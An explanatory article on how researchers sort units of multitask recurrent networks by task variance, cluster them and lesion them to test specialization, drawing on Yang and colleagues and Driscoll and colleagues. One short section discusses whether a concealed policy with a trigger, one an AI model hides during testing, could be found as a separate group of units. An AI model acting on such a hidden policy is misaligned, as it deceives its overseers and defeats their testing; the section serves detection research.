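# Sorting a network's units by task and removing them to test for specialization

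## What does it mean for part of a network to be specialized?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, or artificial neurons, joined by weighted connections. One network can learn many tasks, and some of its units may serve only a few of them. Researchers call these units specialized. To look for them, researchers record each unit's activity while the network performs each task, and they silence chosen units to see which tasks it then fails at.

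The question comes from the study of the brain. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) list separate human brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other minds and reasoning about the physical world, and ask whether the models behind chatbots divide up in a similar way. Artificial networks suit this work because a researcher can observe every unit and silence any of them. Much of the later research starts from a 2019 study by Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues at New York University, who trained single networks on 20 tasks borrowed from experiments with animals. Yang explains in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* that the group wanted to know why the brain has several areas at all, and suspected that a system with many tasks would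 need to specialize.

### Units, activation functions and training

A unit's activity at each moment is a single number. To compute it, the network multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, maps every sum to a value between −1 and +1, so a tanh unit's activity levels off as the sum grows, whereas the activity of a ReLU or softplus unit can keep rising.

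Yang and colleagues used recurrent networks, in which units feed back onto one another and the network processes its input step by step in time. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the basic form:

$$r_t = f(W_r r_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here *r* is the list of all the units' activities, *x* is the external input, *b* holds the biases, *f* is the activation function, and the two *W*s are tables of connection weights. The activity at time *t* depends on the current input and the activity one step earlier. This feedback lets a network retain information about a stimulus after it ends.

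Training begins with random weights. The training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error between its output and the correct output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. If there are several tasks, the program can interleave them by picking a task at random for each small batch of examples, so the weights have to suit all the tasks at once. The program can instead train the network on one task until it performs it well before moving to the next, which can leave the network organized differently. Nobody assigns units to tasks in either case. The error depends only on the output, so any division of labour among the units arises from training.

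### One trial under two rules

In the simplest tasks in the 2019 study, a trial begins with a fixation signal, which means that the network should not respond yet. A stimulus then appears at some angle on a circle, say 90 degrees. Throughout the trial, the network also receives a rule input that specifies the task. This input has one unit per task, with the current task's unit set to 1 and the others to 0. The correct response is 90 degrees if the rule is "respond toward the stimulus" and 270 degrees if it is "respond away from it". When the fixation signal goes off, the network answers through a ring of 32 output units, each of which stands for a direction. Yang and colleagues counted a trial as correct if the network had waited as required and its answer fell within 36 degrees of the target.

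The stimulus is identical under both rules, so the difference in behaviour must come from how the rule input affects the units in between. Under either rule, those units must register the angle and produce a response in some direction, but only the "away" rule requires them to reverse the direction. The study also had delayed versions of both tasks, making four tasks that combine a few steps in different ways. In the delayed versions, the stimulus vanishes before the response is due, so the network has to hold the angle in memory.

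### Private units, shared units, or units for common steps

Before looking inside their networks, Yang and colleagues described three ways the units might divide such tasks among themselves. Each task could have its own units, used for no other task. At the opposite extreme, every unit could take part in every task. Or the units could handle steps that several tasks have in common, so that two tasks share units to the extent that they share steps.

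In the four tasks above, silencing a group of units would have different effects under each possibility. If each task had private units, there would be four groups, and silencing one would ruin only its own task, such as the delayed "away" task. The network would in effect have learned to reverse an angle twice, once for the immediate task and once for the delayed one. If tasks shared units for common steps, one group might reverse angles and another might remember them. Silencing the memory group would then damage both delayed tasks, and silencing the reversal group would damage both "away" tasks. If every unit worked for every task, silencing any sizeable group would do some harm to all four. Even a randomly connected network can in principle solve several tasks this way, by mixing stimuli and rule inputs in enough different combinations.

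A unit can be specialized for one task or for a step, such as memory, that several tasks share. The two are easy to confuse, so researchers describe each unit by its whole profile across tasks. Yang and colleagues introduced task variance, which measures how much a unit's activity varies across the stimuli of one task, averaged over time. A related score, fractional task variance, runs from −1 to +1 and shows which of two tasks makes the unit's activity vary more. Units with similar task-variance profiles form a cluster.

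At least one brain region has something close to private units. *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks* reports that in the posterior medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, different populations of neurons can serve the same function in different tasks, even when the tasks require the same information.

A network may also keep two jobs separate without giving either job its own units. Suppose that one signal carries a remembered angle and another carries the reversal, and that unit A's activity is the sum of the two signals while unit B's is the first minus the second. Each unit then looks as if it does both jobs. But adding the two activities gives twice the first signal, and subtracting B's from A's gives twice the second. If the activity of each unit is one axis of a space, the two jobs lie along diagonal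 directions in it. One or more such directions span a subspace, which need not line up with any single unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes trained networks of this kind, which appear unspecialized when analyzed unit by unit but separate clearly when analyzed by subspace.

### Mixed selectivity

A unit is selective for a variable, such as the angle of a stimulus, if its activity changes with the value of that variable. Many units are selective for more than one thing. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) described such neurons in the prefrontal cortex in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. Their term for this property, mixed selectivity, is now also used for artificial networks. It applies to units that respond in several tasks and to units that respond to several variables within one task.

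Mixing can look like disorder, but the "toward" and "away" rules show why a network may need it. Suppose the stimulus can appear only on the left or on the right. The network should answer "left" in two cases: when the stimulus is on the left and the rule is "toward", and when it is on the right and the rule is "away". Take one unit that is at 1 when the stimulus is on the left, another that is at 1 when the rule is "away", and let both be at 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of these two can give the answer, because each signal alone has to raise the output and the two together have to leave it low. Now add a unit that is active only when the stimulus is on the left *and* the rule is "away". The sum

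left + away − 2 × (left and away)

comes to 1 in the two cases where the answer should be "left" and to 0 in the other two. The added unit combines its variables in a nonlinear way, meaning that its response to the pair is more than the sum of its responses to each. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information* gives the general version of this advantage: nonlinear mixing lets later neurons read out complicated patterns with very simple operations.

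The added unit has mixed selectivity because it responds to a combination of rule and stimulus. It is also specialized by task, because its activity changes with the stimulus only when the rule is "away". Finding mixed selectivity for variables therefore does not show whether a network has units specialized for particular tasks.

*A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a display, depending on a cue. About 21.6% of its units responded to both the cue and the stimulus, a pattern called mixed selectivity. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023), a review, reports mixed selectivity in many brain regions. It adds that a population can still have structure when its single neurons respond in complicated ways.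 Most real networks probably fall somewhere between complete randomness and perfect order.

### Selectivity and causal need

A unit can be active during a task, and its activity can even track every detail of the task, without the network needing that unit to perform it. Other units may carry the same information, or the unit's output may have little effect on the response. To test whether the network depends on particular units, or on a particular direction of activity, researchers lesion the network by silencing those units or removing that direction, then run the tasks again. Nothing else changes, so a drop in performance shows that the intact network relied on what they removed.

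A unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), using networks that classify images. They scored each unit's selectivity from 0 (the same average activity for every class of image) to 1 (active for one class only), then silenced units and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks that sort small photographs into ten categories, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

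*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied within months that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. Silencing a unit that responds to beds hardly changes a network's average score across all kinds of scene, but highly selective units can be crucial for recognizing particular classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), which reviews both results, reports a weak correlation, about 0.22 in size, between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. Some selective units are critical for a class, but many are unimportant. In a network with many tasks, the experimenter therefore has to score every task separately after a lesion, since an average would hide the loss of one.

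When a network can lose a selective unit without harm, redundancy is often the reason. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses a simple classifier that detects machine-written text by reading the 9,216 neurons of BERT, an older language model. The study picked out the 53 to 92 most informative neurons and replaced each one's activity with its average. For text from GPT-4, the classifier's accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for neurons picked at random, because thousands of other neurons carried much the same information. The study measured only the classifier's accuracy and gave BERT itself no task, so it is better evidence of where information sits than of what BERT needs. The same duplication could still protect a task from a lesion.

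Brains can also recover. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced an area on one side of the brain in four monkeys (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*). Neurons there are active while a monkey decides between looking left and right. At first the animals became biased against choices on the opposite side. In most sessions the bias had nearly gone after 500 trials, although the area was still silent, presumably because other areas had taken over. An experimenter who looked only at the later trials would have concluded that the area plays no part in such decisions. An artificial network whose weights stay fixed during the test cannot relearn in this way, so the main worry there is duplicate units.

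A unit can also matter to a task without being selective for it. A unit with constant activity isn't selective for any task, but other units may rely on its steady input, so silencing it could disrupt them all. Harm after a lesion is therefore weak evidence that the silenced units were dedicated to the task that failed. A double dissociation, in which one lesion harms task A but spares task B and another harms B but spares A, is more informative because general damage to the network would not easily produce that pattern.

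*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also observes that silencing units in a trained network cannot show whether they needed to become selective. Testing that requires intervening during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that when experimenters pushed networks toward more or less selectivity during training, selectivity was neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

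### A policy that a model does not show

Specialization bears on a safety question, which is whether researchers could find a concealed policy inside an AI model. A policy is the way a model maps situations to actions. A concealed policy is one that the model follows only in some situations and does not show when people test it, and the input or situation that activates it is its trigger. A concealed policy might occupy units of its own, which would use capacity that ordinary behaviour could otherwise have had, and a researcher might find those units. Morcos and colleagues reason similarly about memorization: a network that stores arbitrary answers one by one should use more of its capacity than a network that has found a general pattern. Alternatively, the concealed policy might reuse the units of ordinary behaviour, in which case there might be no separate group of units to find. According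 to the Simons Foundation's account of the 2019 study, networks that learn tasks one after another reuse units in a similar way, giving extra jobs to units already in use.

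## How are units sorted by the tasks they serve?

Sorting a network's units by task requires one score that works for every task, whether the task is to remember an angle or to compare two stimuli. Yang, Song and colleagues (2017) introduced task variance for this purpose in *Clustering and compositionality of task representations in a neural network*, an early version of the 2019 study. They reasoned that a unit which helps with a task should respond differently to the task's different stimuli, because a unit that responds the same way to every stimulus carries no information about which one was shown.

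The 2019 study applied the score to networks of 256 units that had learned 20 tasks. Three were "toward" tasks and three were "away" tasks. In five decision tasks, two stimuli appeared together and the network had to respond toward the stronger one. In five delayed decision tasks, the stimuli appeared one after the other, so the network had to remember the first. In four matching tasks, the network had to respond or hold still depending on whether two successive stimuli matched. Stimuli arrived through two separate sets of input units, or modalities, which stand for features such as motion and colour.

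### Computing task variance

Yang and colleagues ran the trained network on one task at a time, using many stimulus conditions that covered the full range the task allows. For the decision tasks, they varied the direction of the stimuli from 0 to 360 degrees and the difference in strength between the two stimuli. Each unit had received its own random noise during training, but they turned this off for the analysis because it would have added variation unrelated to the stimulus.

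At each time point, they took the variance of a unit's activity across the conditions. They then averaged these variances over time, leaving out the fixation period at the start of the trial, when no stimulus has appeared yet. For unit *i* and task *A*, the formula is

$$TV_i(A) = \left\langle \left[\, r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j,t) \rangle_j \,\right]^2 \right\rangle_{j,t}$$

where *r* is the unit's activity in condition *j* at time *t*, and angle brackets mean an average over whatever the subscript lists.

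Suppose a task has four conditions and a unit's activities at one time point are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, so the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, and their mean, the variance, is 0.05. If the variance is 0.05 for half of the trial and 0.01 for the other half, the unit's task variance is the mean over the trial, 0.03.

The order of the two steps matters. A unit might be active early in the trial for one stimulus and late for another, and its average activity over the whole trial could be identical for both. Averaging over time first would hide this difference, but taking the variance at each moment first detects it.

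Task variance does not depend on which stimulus a unit responds to most. A unit that is most active at 90 degrees and one that is most active at 270 degrees can have the same score. This is useful for sorting by task, because a network needs units for every angle and the researcher does not want a separate group for each. But units with the same scores can therefore have quite different incoming and outgoing connections.

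The score depends on which stimuli the experimenter presents. A unit that responds only to a stimulus missing from the test set will appear inactive. Recordings from animals also contain noise, which cannot be switched off and inflates every variance. When Yang and colleagues scored recordings from two monkeys, they had to merge 36 stimulus conditions into four so that each condition's average included more trials. To check how much noise affected the scores, they recomputed them after shuffling the trial labels. The shuffled scores should be close to zero if noise had little influence.

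### Units that signal only the rule or the time

A unit that stays at 1 throughout one task and at 0 throughout the other 19 has zero task variance in all 20, because its activity never differs between stimuli within a task. This is so even though its activity shows whether the network is performing that one task. A unit that only tracks how much time has passed also has zero task variance. A unit that follows only the network's response has task variance above zero, since the correct response depends on the stimulus.

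Before grouping the units, Yang and colleagues summed each unit's task variances over all tasks and dropped every unit whose total was below 0.001. This removes units that signal only the rule or the time. They acknowledged the exclusion and found that their results did not depend strongly on the exact threshold. They used a threshold because units with very low task variance mostly reflect injected noise, but that reason does not apply to the unit in the example, whose activity is strong and reliable. Other units might even need its steady signal to perform the right task. Because the dropped unit belongs to no cluster, silencing the clusters one by one leaves it active.

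How much this matters depends on how many units carry only the rule. Yang and colleagues found that most units in the 2017 network were strongly selective for the rule but also responded to other things. For instance, the units that served the "away" tasks were highly active only when the network was given an "away" rule and the stimulus was near their preferred direction. Such units have high task variance and stay in the analysis.

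### From scores to clusters

Each remaining unit now has 20 task variances. Yang and colleagues divided all 20 by the unit's largest, so every unit's highest score became 1. A unit with variances of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.10 in three tasks would get the profile 1, 0.05 and 0.25. A unit with variances of 0.04, 0.002 and 0.01 would get the same profile, although its activity varies far less. The division keeps the pattern across tasks and discards the overall size. The threshold has to come first because otherwise a unit with a barely measurable response would count as much as any other.

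They then grouped the profiles with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres among the profiles. It assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Every unit ends up in exactly one cluster.

K-means will divide any set of units into as many clusters as the researcher asks for, so the researcher needs a way to choose *k*. Yang and colleagues used the silhouette score, which compares a unit's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the next nearest one:

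$$s_i = \frac{d_{i,\text{inter}} - d_{i,\text{intra}}}{\max(d_{i,\text{intra}},\, d_{i,\text{inter}})}$$

Here *d*-intra is the average distance between the unit's profile and those of the other units in its cluster, and *d*-inter is its average distance from the units of the nearest other cluster. If these are 0.3 and 1.2, the unit's score is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. A unit halfway between two clusters scores 0. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all units. Yang and colleagues computed this average for every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and kept the number with the highest score.

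In their example network, this gave about 15 clusters. In the 2017 version, Yang and colleagues increased *k* one step at a time, stopped as soon as one more cluster would have lowered the score, and got about 10. That rule can stop at a small early peak and miss a higher one later. The two versions may have analyzed different networks, so the rule may not explain the whole difference, but clearly not every reasonable procedure would find the same number of clusters. The search also starts at two clusters, so it cannot return just one, and a result of two may mean two real groups or no grouping at all.

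A researcher who already has certain tasks in mind can skip the clustering. Yang and colleagues counted a unit as an "away" unit if its task variances for the three "away" tasks added up to more than its task variances for the other 17. One k-means cluster consisted mainly of these units. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence for the clustering, because both methods start from the same task variances.

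### Comparing two tasks

The profiles give an overview of the whole network, but they make it hard to see how two particular tasks share units. For that, Yang and colleagues used fractional task variance, or FTV:

$$\text{FTV} = \frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B}$$

Here *V*_A and *V*_B are the unit's task variances in tasks A and B. If they are 0.40 and 0.02, the unit's FTV is 0.38/0.42, or 0.90. A unit with a score near +1 varies almost only in task A, and one with a score near −1 varies almost only in task B. At 0.5, a unit's variance in A is three times its variance in B. Like the profiles, FTV does not depend on the overall size of the variances, so variances of 0.004 and 0.0002 also give 0.90.

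For each of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 tasks, Yang and colleagues computed the FTV of every unit active in at least one of the two tasks and plotted the distribution of scores. They informally sorted the resulting shapes into five types and illustrated each with one pair. The pairs for the mixed and disjoint-equal types involve a decision in which both modalities carry stimuli and the rule determines which one the network must ignore. Another pair uses two categories, each covering half the circle of directions. In one task, the network must respond when two successive stimuli fall in the same half, and in the other, when they fall in different halves.

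| Shape | Example pair | Distribution of FTV | How the tasks share units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Decision with modality 1 alone; "away" task | Peaks at −1 and +1, little between | Each task has nearly separate units |
| Inclusive | Delayed decision with modality 1; the same decision without the delay | Strongly skewed toward the delayed task | Units for the immediate task also serve the delayed one |
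| Mixed | Decision with modality 1 alone; decision with both present, ignoring modality 2 | One broad hump around 0 | The tasks use overlapping units, to varying degrees |
| Disjoint-equal | Decision ignoring modality 2; decision ignoring modality 1 | Peaks at −1, 0 and +1 | Each task has its own units, and a third group serves both equally |
| Disjoint-mixed | Respond to the same category; respond to different categories | Many scores at the ends, the rest spread between | Many units serve one task only, and others serve both to varying degrees |

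Some of these shapes fit what the tasks require. A delayed decision needs everything an immediate one does, plus memory, so it is unsurprising that no units varied only in the immediate task. The two decisions in the disjoint-equal pair use different modalities, but both end by comparing two strengths. That would explain why each has its own group of units for selecting the input, while both share a group for the comparison.

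To study the disjoint-equal pair further, Yang and colleagues sorted units into three groups, one for each peak. They used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the first task's share of the unit's combined variance. Units above 0.9 formed one group, units below 0.1 another, and units between 0.4 and 0.6 the shared group. On the usual FTV scale, these cut-offs correspond to scores above 0.8, below −0.8, and between −0.2 and 0.2. The remaining units belonged to no group.

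An FTV near 0 means that a unit's activity varies about equally in both tasks, but the unit may still have a different role in each. Its activity could represent the direction of the stimulus in one task and the direction of the response in the other. To check, a researcher has to examine what the activity represents or how the unit is connected.

### A control that mixes the units

Peaks at −1 and +1 would mean little if any way of dividing the same activity among units produced them. To check, Yang and colleagues created artificial units by mixing the real ones. At each moment, they multiplied the list of all the units' activities by a random orthogonal matrix, *M*:

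$$r^{\text{rot}}_t = M r_t$$

Multiplying the units' activity by an orthogonal matrix rotates it, and may also reflect it, but preserves the distance between any two activity patterns and the total variance in each task. Each resulting artificial unit is a weighted sum of all the real ones.

Suppose one unit has a task variance of 0.4 in task A and 0 in task B, and a second unit has 0 in A and 0.4 in B. Their FTVs are +1 and −1. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with two artificial units, the sum and the difference of their activities, each divided by √2. Each artificial unit has a variance of 0.2 in both tasks, so both FTVs are 0, although the tasks are as separate as before.

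In the trained networks, rotating the activity clearly changed the FTV distributions. The separation between tasks was therefore more closely aligned with individual units than it would have been if the same activity had lain along random directions. A network whose FTVs cluster around 0 may still use different subspaces for different tasks, which FTV alone would not detect.

### Scoring each period of a task

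A single score per task doesn't show when in the trial a unit's activity varied. Suppose the score for a delayed task is an average over three periods of equal length: a stimulus, a memory delay and a response. One unit has a variance of 0.06 during the stimulus and 0 in the other periods. Another has a variance of 0.06 during the delay and 0 in the other periods. Both have a task variance of 0.02, although the first may register the stimulus and the second may store it.

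The 2017 version already included a score for separate periods. Yang and colleagues used it to find a cluster that varied strongly during the response but not during the stimulus, and that presumably helps produce responses. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) based their whole analysis on periods. They kept 15 of the 20 tasks because their simplified stimulus input could not show two stimuli at once in the same modality.

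Driscoll and colleagues split the tasks into periods and treated each period as a separate computation because a recurrent network's dynamics depend on its input. Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within a period and change only when a new one begins, for example when the stimulus vanishes. The activity therefore evolves under one fixed set of dynamics within each period. When the input changes, so do the dynamics, and the network can go from processing a stimulus to remembering it.

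Like Yang and colleagues, they switched off the units' noise and left out the initial fixation period. They computed the variance through time rather than averaging it over time, because they were interested in how activity unfolds. This gave a table with a row for each task period and a column for each unit, and they divided each column by its largest entry. After sorting, the table showed blocks of units whose activity varied in periods with similar demands. For example, the units that varied when the network had to respond to a stimulus that had just arrived were different from those that varied when it responded from memory.

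Driscoll and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that variance reflects useful activity. Their training penalized activity, so any departure from zero probably helped with some task. This argument is weaker for networks trained without such a penalty, such as those in the 2017 version. Those networks were trained on output error alone, so a unit's activity could vary with the stimulus even if nothing depended on it.

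Blocks in the table might also come from the design of the tasks, because tasks with similar inputs could drive similar units even before any learning. To test this, Driscoll and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks. Units in one network have no counterparts in another, so they measured how strongly each pair of rows correlated within a network, which shows which task periods use similar units, and compared these correlations between networks. The correlations in trained networks were more similar to one another than to those in untrained networks, so the blocks arose largely from learning.

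### Where one cluster ends and the next begins

Driscoll and colleagues replaced k-means with hierarchical clustering by Ward's method. This method starts with each unit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance within clusters, until only one cluster is left. The mergers form a tree, or dendrogram, in which similar units join near the bottom and dissimilar groups join near the top. Driscoll and colleagues built one tree for the units and another for the task periods.

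They preferred a tree to k-means because the networks' computations seemed to have levels. The first division separated computations on stimuli from those that produce responses, and later divisions made finer distinctions, such as between the "toward" and "away" treatments of a stimulus. K-means produces a flat list of clusters, which would not show that some are closely related.

Researchers get separate clusters from a tree by cutting it at some height, and a higher cut gives fewer, broader clusters. Driscoll and colleagues tried between 3 and 40 clusters and chose the cut with the best silhouette score. In an example network of 128 units, they labeled the clusters from a to z, so the average cluster held about five units.

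The silhouette score gives a repeatable way to choose where to cut the tree, but the resulting clusters need not reflect natural divisions. It selects the single cut that makes clusters most compact and distinct on average, though one branch may divide most clearly at a high level and another at a low one. Driscoll and colleagues reported that their clustering results held up under different clustering methods and network settings, but they described the threshold between branches as arbitrary. In some silencing tests, they combined clusters that the cut had separated, joining t and u to test memory for categories and a and b to test memory for exact angles.

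## What happened when clusters were removed from networks trained on many tasks?

Units that vary together in certain tasks may still be unnecessary for those tasks. To check whether they were needed, Yang and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from a trained network of 256 softplus units and tested the network on all 20 tasks after each removal. They removed a cluster by setting every weight leading out of its units to zero, both to other units and to the output. The removed units still received input and had activity, but it no longer affected anything else.

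In their 2019 study, Yang and colleagues found that removing a cluster largely hurt the tasks in which its activity varied. One cluster mattered for the three "away" tasks, another for decisions that rely on modality 1, and another for decisions that rely on modality 2. A further cluster served both the decision tasks and the delayed decision tasks, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign that decision-making and working memory share units in such a network. A shared cluster is plausible because both families of tasks end in a comparison of two strengths. The study's chart of lesion results shows 12 clusters, although the text gives about 15.

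They got similar results when they trained networks again with the same settings. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* also reports comparable selective damage in softplus networks retrained on 11 of the tasks.

### Removing the units that reverse an angle

The 2017 version of the study gives the most detail on the "away" units. When Yang and colleagues removed all of them at once, the network failed completely at the three "away" tasks but performed the other tasks about as well as before. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm, so the failure came from losing these particular units.

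The damage was selective because of how the rule inputs connect to the "away" units. The rule inputs for the three "away" tasks have strong positive weights onto these units, and the rule inputs for the other tasks have negative weights onto them. Softplus turns a strongly negative sum into an activity close to 0, so the units are almost silent unless an "away" rule is on. Removing them therefore has little effect on the other tasks.

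When an "away" rule is on, the connections also reverse the direction of the response. Each "away" unit receives its strongest input from stimuli at one angle and sends its strongest output to the response unit on the opposite side of the circle. For example, a unit that prefers a stimulus at 90 degrees drives a response at 270 degrees. The "away" units excite one another and strongly inhibit the rest of the network, which holds back the response toward the stimulus that other units would otherwise produce.

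The three "away" tasks are the only ones in the set that require a reversal, so the lesion alone can't show whether the cluster is for reversing angles or for those tasks. The wiring suggests it is for reversing angles, because the same units do this through the same connections whether the response is immediate or delayed.

### Choosing which modality to ignore

In the 2019 study, Yang and colleagues worked out a second circuit, for two decision tasks that use the same stimuli but different rules. Two stimuli appear together, at least 90 degrees apart, and each has one strength in modality 1 and another in modality 2. One rule requires a response toward the stimulus that is stronger in modality 1, and the other toward the stimulus that is stronger in modality 2, with the remaining modality ignored in each case. Suppose a stimulus at 90 degrees has a strength of 1.04 in modality 1 and 0.92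 in modality 2, and a stimulus at 270 degrees has strengths of 0.96 and 1.08. The correct response is 90 degrees under the first rule and 270 degrees under the second.

These tasks are hard to learn because a network can be right about 75% of the time without using the rule. If it adds the two modalities together, it is right on the half of trials where both favour the same stimulus, and on about half of the rest. Networks tended to get stuck on this strategy, so Yang and colleagues presented these two tasks five times as often as the others during training.

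After training, they sorted units into three groups by the first task's share of the combined variance, from 0 to 1, then removed each group in turn. Group 1 varied almost only when the network had to ignore modality 2, and group 2 almost only when it had to ignore modality 1. Group 12 (read "one-two") varied about equally in both tasks.

| Group removed | What the network could no longer do well | What stayed intact |
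|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Decide by modality 1 while ignoring modality 2 | The other four decision tasks |
| Group 2 | Decide by modality 2 while ignoring modality 1 | The other four decision tasks |
| Group 12 | All five decision tasks | None of the decision tasks |

The lesions of groups 1 and 2 form a double dissociation, since each ruined the decision that the other spared. To see how the groups work together, Yang and colleagues examined the average weights between them. They compared only units whose preferred angles were within 30 degrees of each other, because averaging over all angles would have blurred the pattern.

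Modality 1 has strong connections to group 1 that vary with angle, but no such connections to group 2. Groups 1 and 2 each excite themselves, inhibit each other, and excite group 12, which also receives direct input from both modalities. All three groups connect to the output, but group 12 matters most for the decision. The rule input for ignoring modality 1 suppresses group 1 through strong negative weights, and the rule input for ignoring modality 2 suppresses group 2 in the same way.

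When the rule is "ignore modality 2", the rule input silences group 2, which frees group 1 from inhibition. Group 1 responds to the strengths in modality 1 and passes them on to group 12. Group 12 also receives some input from modality 2 directly, but the extra drive from group 1 presumably biases the comparison toward modality 1. The output then follows group 12.

This circuit also helps explain why a network without group 1 could still make decisions when modality 1 was the only one present, even though group 1 carries modality 1. The direct input to group 12 is probably enough in that case, because there is no second modality to ignore. The network seems to need group 1 to prioritize modality 1 over modality 2, rather than to detect modality 1.

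### Fixed points and ring attractors

Yang and colleagues had found that lesions did selective damage, but outside the circuits they traced by hand they left open why. Driscoll and colleagues took up that question with networks trained on 15 of the tasks. They treated the list of all the units' activities as a single point, the network's state, and studied how the state moves. Without noise, and in the notation used earlier, their networks followed the rule

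$$r_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\, r_t + \gamma f(W_r r_t + W_x x + b)$$

with γ set to 0.2, so each step takes the activity a fifth of the way from its old value to a new one. A fixed point is a state that this rule leaves where it is. Setting both *r*'s to the same value, *r\**, gives

$$r^* = f(W_r r^* + W_x x + b)$$

Because the input *x* appears in the equation, changing it can move, create or remove fixed points. Each period of a task has its own inputs and therefore its own set of fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues found these points by numerical search and included states that change very slowly compared with the length of a task.

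Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation by a factor that can be below or above 1, depending on the deviation's direction. After 20 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 12% of the deviation, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost seven times as large. A fixed point is an attractor, like the bottom of a bowl, if deviations shrink in every direction. If they grow in some direction, the fixed point resembles the top of a ridge, and a network can use it to make a choice because the state falls away to one side or the other.

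If the number is about 1, deviations neither shrink nor grow. A ring attractor is a closed loop of such points. It works like a circular trough, where a ball rolls in from either side but stays wherever it lands along the loop. The position along the ring can stand for any angle from 0 to 360 degrees, so the network can retain an angle after the stimulus has gone.

Driscoll and colleagues first observed this in a network trained on only one task, responding toward a stimulus from memory. Before the stimulus appears, the network's state rests at a fixed point in the middle of a ring. The stimulus pushes the state outward in a direction that depends on the stimulus's angle. When the stimulus disappears, the inputs and fixed points return to exactly what they were before. But the state now starts from a different place, so it settles on the ring instead of returning to the middle, and its position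 on the ring preserves the angle.

During the delay, the network must hold the angle without responding to it. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activities, so the network can keep the output at zero by storing the angle in a pattern whose contributions cancel out. Suppose the output equals unit A's activity minus unit B's. The network could store one value as A = 1 and B = 1 and another as A = 2 and B = 2, and the output would be 0 in both cases. To release the stored value, the network has to change the pattern, for example to A = 1.5 and B = 0.5 in the first case and A = 3 and B = 1 in the second. The output is then 1 or 2. In the trained network, the ring turned in this way when the fixation signal went off, from directions that don't affect the output into directions that do.

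Driscoll and colleagues tested whether the ring during the delay and the ring during the response were the same structure by blending the inputs of the two periods in steps of 5% and locating the fixed points at every step. The ring was present throughout and turned smoothly. They used the same test to compare tasks, and found that a network that learned both the "toward" and "away" versions of the memory task used different stable fixed points while the stimulus was on, but one shared ring afterwards. The position on that ring corresponded to the direction of the response, so the network had already reversed the angle for the "away" task before storing it, and the two tasks could proceed identically from then on.

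Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern of dynamics a dynamical motif. A motif consists of fixed points and the movement of the state around them, and it performs one step, such as storing an angle. Networks with nearly ten times as many units, trained without noise, still shared motifs between the two memory tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. In the blending test, a smooth path between two inputs is good evidence for one shared motif, but an abrupt change does not prove that there are two, because a different route between the inputs might have been smooth.

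### Six lesions of dynamical motifs

Driscoll and colleagues lesioned a network of 128 softplus units trained on all 15 tasks. They silenced the chosen units for the whole trial, measured performance on every task, and searched for the fixed points again in the damaged network. They intended each lesion to disable one step, and compared a case that needs that step with one that does not.

| Clusters removed | Step | Where the network needs the step | Comparison |
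|---|---|---|---|
| c | Releasing a response after a delay | Response period of the "toward" and "away" memory tasks | Stimulus period of the same tasks |
| f | Reversing the angle of a stimulus | "Away" memory task | "Toward" memory task |
| g | Processing modality 1 | Delayed decision with modality 1 | Delayed decision with modality 2 |
| k | Processing modality 2 | Delayed decision with modality 2 | Delayed decision with modality 1 |
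| t and u | Remembering a category | Responding if two stimuli fall in the same category | Delayed decision with modality 1 |
| a and b | Remembering an exact angle | Delayed decision with modality 1 | Responding if two stimuli fall in the same category |

Tasks that did not use the damaged motif were largely unaffected. Each modality lesion impaired tasks that the other spared, as in the 2019 study, and the same was true of the two memory lesions. The memory result is informative because both tasks require memory, but the network uses a ring to remember an exact angle and two separate attractors, one for each answer, to remember a category. The units in cluster f vary while the stimulus is present, which confirms that the reversal takes place early.

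Removing cluster c is the clearest example of how a lesion can disrupt one part of a trial but not another. The cluster's units vary mainly during the response periods of tasks with a delayed response, and removing them reduced performance only in those tasks. In the two memory tasks, the network's state still moved to almost the same stable fixed point while the stimulus was on. But when the fixation signal went off, the ring hardly turned toward the directions that the output reads, so the remembered angle did not reach the output.

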